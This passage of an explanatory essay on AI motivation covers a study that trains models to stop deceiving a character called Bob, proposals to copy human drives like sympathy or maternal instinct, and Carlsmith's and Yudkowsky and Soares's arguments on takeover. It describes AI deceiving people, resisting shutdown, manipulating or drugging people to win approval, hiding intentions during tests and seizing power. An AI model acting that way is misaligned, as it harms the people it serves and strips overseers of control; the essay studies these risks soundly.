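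They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they described. One prompt told the model that it planned to steal an object and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other told it that a man called Bob planned to steal the object and asked which room it would suggest to Bob. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on the two prompts at one layer:

loss = average of (activity for self − activity for Bob)²

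If a layer had just two units, with activity of 2 and 5 for the first prompt and 4 and 1 for the second, the loss would be (4 + 16)/2, or 10. Training adjusted the model to reduce this loss.

In the main test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is. The table shows how often each model deceived him by pointing to the wrong room.

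| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

After training, the models could still distinguish Bob's point of view from their own. When asked where Bob thought an object was, two always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95% of the time. The training's effect on deception carried over unevenly to new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but the smallest still deceived him more than 99% of the time.

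The models may have learned something much narrower than honesty. If you wanted an object, you would direct yourself to the room that contains it, so a model that treats Bob like itself will direct him there too. The other stories also tested whether the model would help Bob find something he wanted. An instruction to be honest is also a weak comparison, since ordinary training on honest answers might have worked just as well.

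Byrnes's theory suggests two further doubts. Similar representations of itself and others may help a model recognise what someone else feels, but they don't determine whether the model is pleased or sorry about it. And if later training rewarded the model for deceiving Bob, it could learn to treat him differently from itself again. Carauleanu and colleagues changed how three fairly small models answer certain questions, which is far from giving them concern for others.

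### Maternal instincts, bodily needs and selfless AI

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to build such instincts into AI.

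The example is also awkward because mothers usually care much more about their own children than about anyone else's, and they constantly overrule those children. A baby can influence its mother because evolution has prepared her to respond to its cries, but someone would have to design that response in an AI. Byrnes thinks love would take much the same engineering as sympathy and approval, so Hinton's proposal would face the same unsolved problems.

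In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials and giving them the task of keeping themselves in working order, as living things must. They thought such robots might develop something like feelings, and that linking those feelings to people's feelings might lead the robots to behave well.

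Making a robot care about its own condition would supply the internal warning signals that Heylighen says language models lack. But such a robot would not automatically care about anyone else's condition. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, one of the behaviours safety researchers most want to prevent.

In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley uses evolution in nearly the opposite way. He thinks evolutionary psychology can help define the human values that an AI should serve. The AI itself did not evolve, so it need not have an evolved creature's self-interest. It could understand why people love their children or fear death without sharing those feelings.

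Such an AI would have no selfish reason to compete with people. But evolutionary psychology describes revenge and favouritism as well as kindness, so someone would still have to decide which human desires the AI should satisfy. The AI would also need a motive to serve people, and Byrnes says he does not know how to give a brainlike AI a complicated goal that people can describe only in ordinary language. Even a selfless AI might resist being switched off, because it could not help anyone afterwards.

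### How copied drives could go wrong

An AI built without spite could still be partial, because it would need some way to recognise whose feelings matter. Byrnes thinks people rely partly on innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, which can lead them to worry about a teddy bear or overlook a person. He would tune the AI to care specifically about people, and expects it to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. If people are wrong to tolerate factory farming, this AI would have no sympathy of its own for animals to help it notice the mistake. It could also be too easy to influence, since anyone could exploit its sympathy for people by acting distressed.

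Human drives also developed among people of roughly similar power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a far more intelligent AI might know that nobody could catch it. He replies that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and doesn't mind annoying people when he is sure he is right, so his motive seems to be pride in being honest more than concern for his reputation. Some people also care how they would look to a fictional character, whose opinion they cannot manipulate. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive an extreme difference in power, but only in an AI whose drives were set up the right way. Human history offers little evidence either way, since even dictators depend on other people.

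A powerful AI might also exploit its own drives. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might force people to provide that feedback. Sympathy could also cause trouble by gradually overcoming the restraint that comes from wanting approval. Byrnes answers that very weak sympathy would have no effect and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else. Some strength in between should therefore work, though nobody knows what it is.

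A made-up example shows why the right strength for such drives may be hard to find. Suppose an AI scores each plan by adding the pleasure it would cause to 20 times the approval it would receive. Letting people live ordinary lives gets 10 for pleasure and 10 for approval, a total of 210. Drugging everyone gets 1,000 for pleasure and −100 for approval, a total of −1,000, so the AI rejects it. A more capable AI might invent a drug that gets 10,000 for pleasure. If approval stays at −100, the total rises to 8,000, and the AI favours drugging everyone even though its drives haven't changed.

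The AI could also improve the plan's score by slowly changing what people approve of. Byrnes thinks an AI that took pride in respecting people might foresee this and refuse. Its pride would have to rule out some actions completely, no matter how much pleasure it expected from them.

### Whether safe AI has to be humanlike

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They compare this to human tastes, which evolved to guide our ancestors to food but later led people to make ice cream, a result that would have been hard to predict. They expect a superintelligent AI to take over the world to satisfy its drives, and they think the world that best satisfies those drives would be worthless to humans.

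In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks AI motives could well turn out to be alien, but he sees some evidence against it. Models learn what people mean by honesty early in training, whereas natural selection couldn't make our ancestors aim directly at spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals people can understand, such as completing a task. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems to fit this pattern, but it shows that an AI can do harm without alien goals.

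Carlsmith's main objection is that alien motives don't necessarily lead to disaster. He accepts that if an AI will reshape the whole world to suit its goals, those goals have to be almost exactly right. But he doesn't want developers to build such an AI, since even one with perfect goals would take control away from people. He would rather they build systems that follow instructions and won't seize power or resist being switched off.

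Such refusals have to depend on the action itself. An AI that wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, but an AI that rejects lying would not, even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject seizing power in the same way, whatever good they think they could do with it.

Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats in photographs. Image-recognition systems can make mistakes no human would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, but they still identify most cats correctly in unfamiliar photographs. A slightly wrong concept of a cat matters much more if a system has to create the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing dangerous actions is more like recognising cats, so an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty or obedience could still be safe.

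Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many desires will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that such an AI might still decide not to take over, because it objects to the methods, fears failure or is already fairly content. Developers can also limit its opportunities to do so. This reply is strongest while taking over would be difficult and risky. If an AI could do it easily and in many ways, even a slight desire for more resources might be enough to motivate it.

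Carlsmith acknowledges other problems. An AI with a long-term goal may look for a way to seize power that its rules don't cover, or build another AI that lacks those rules. If its aversion to breaking a rule is too weak, it may break the rule when the stakes are high. If the rule is absolute, the AI may become so cautious about breaking it by accident that it is useless. The AI must also be extremely reliable. If each decision were independent, an AI that refused 99.9% of dangerous opportunities would have only a 37% chance of refusing 1,000 in a row.

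Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it will be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could finish increasing an AI's abilities and test it thoroughly before giving it any dangerous opportunities. But he is very worried that an AI hiding its intentions might pass those tests.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Byrnes about obedience partly because they have different systems in mind. Carlsmith is thinking of language models, which already follow instructions fairly well, and he hopes that somewhat more capable ones will do so about as reliably. Byrnes is thinking of AI that learns mainly from reward. He expects it to flatter people if it wants their immediate approval, and to brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. He thinks only pride in being honest and helpful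 could prevent this, so he wants to copy a human drive.

Even if Carlsmith's approach works, an obedient AI would not necessarily correct people's moral errors. A merchant in the 1780s could have asked it to plan a more profitable slave voyage, and it could have done so without disobeying him or seizing power. People would have had to recognise the wrong themselves, as Clarkson did, and change the instructions. Wei Dai saw this weakness in Christiano's corrigible AI. But people would keep the power to correct their mistakes, which they would lose if an AI with slightly wrong values took control.

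Carlsmith is most optimistic about AI systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with safety research. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power when their drives are strange. Before anyone builds superintelligence, he wants researchers to learn how to make AI motives much more humanlike, or to develop a different kind of AI whose motives people can control more precisely.
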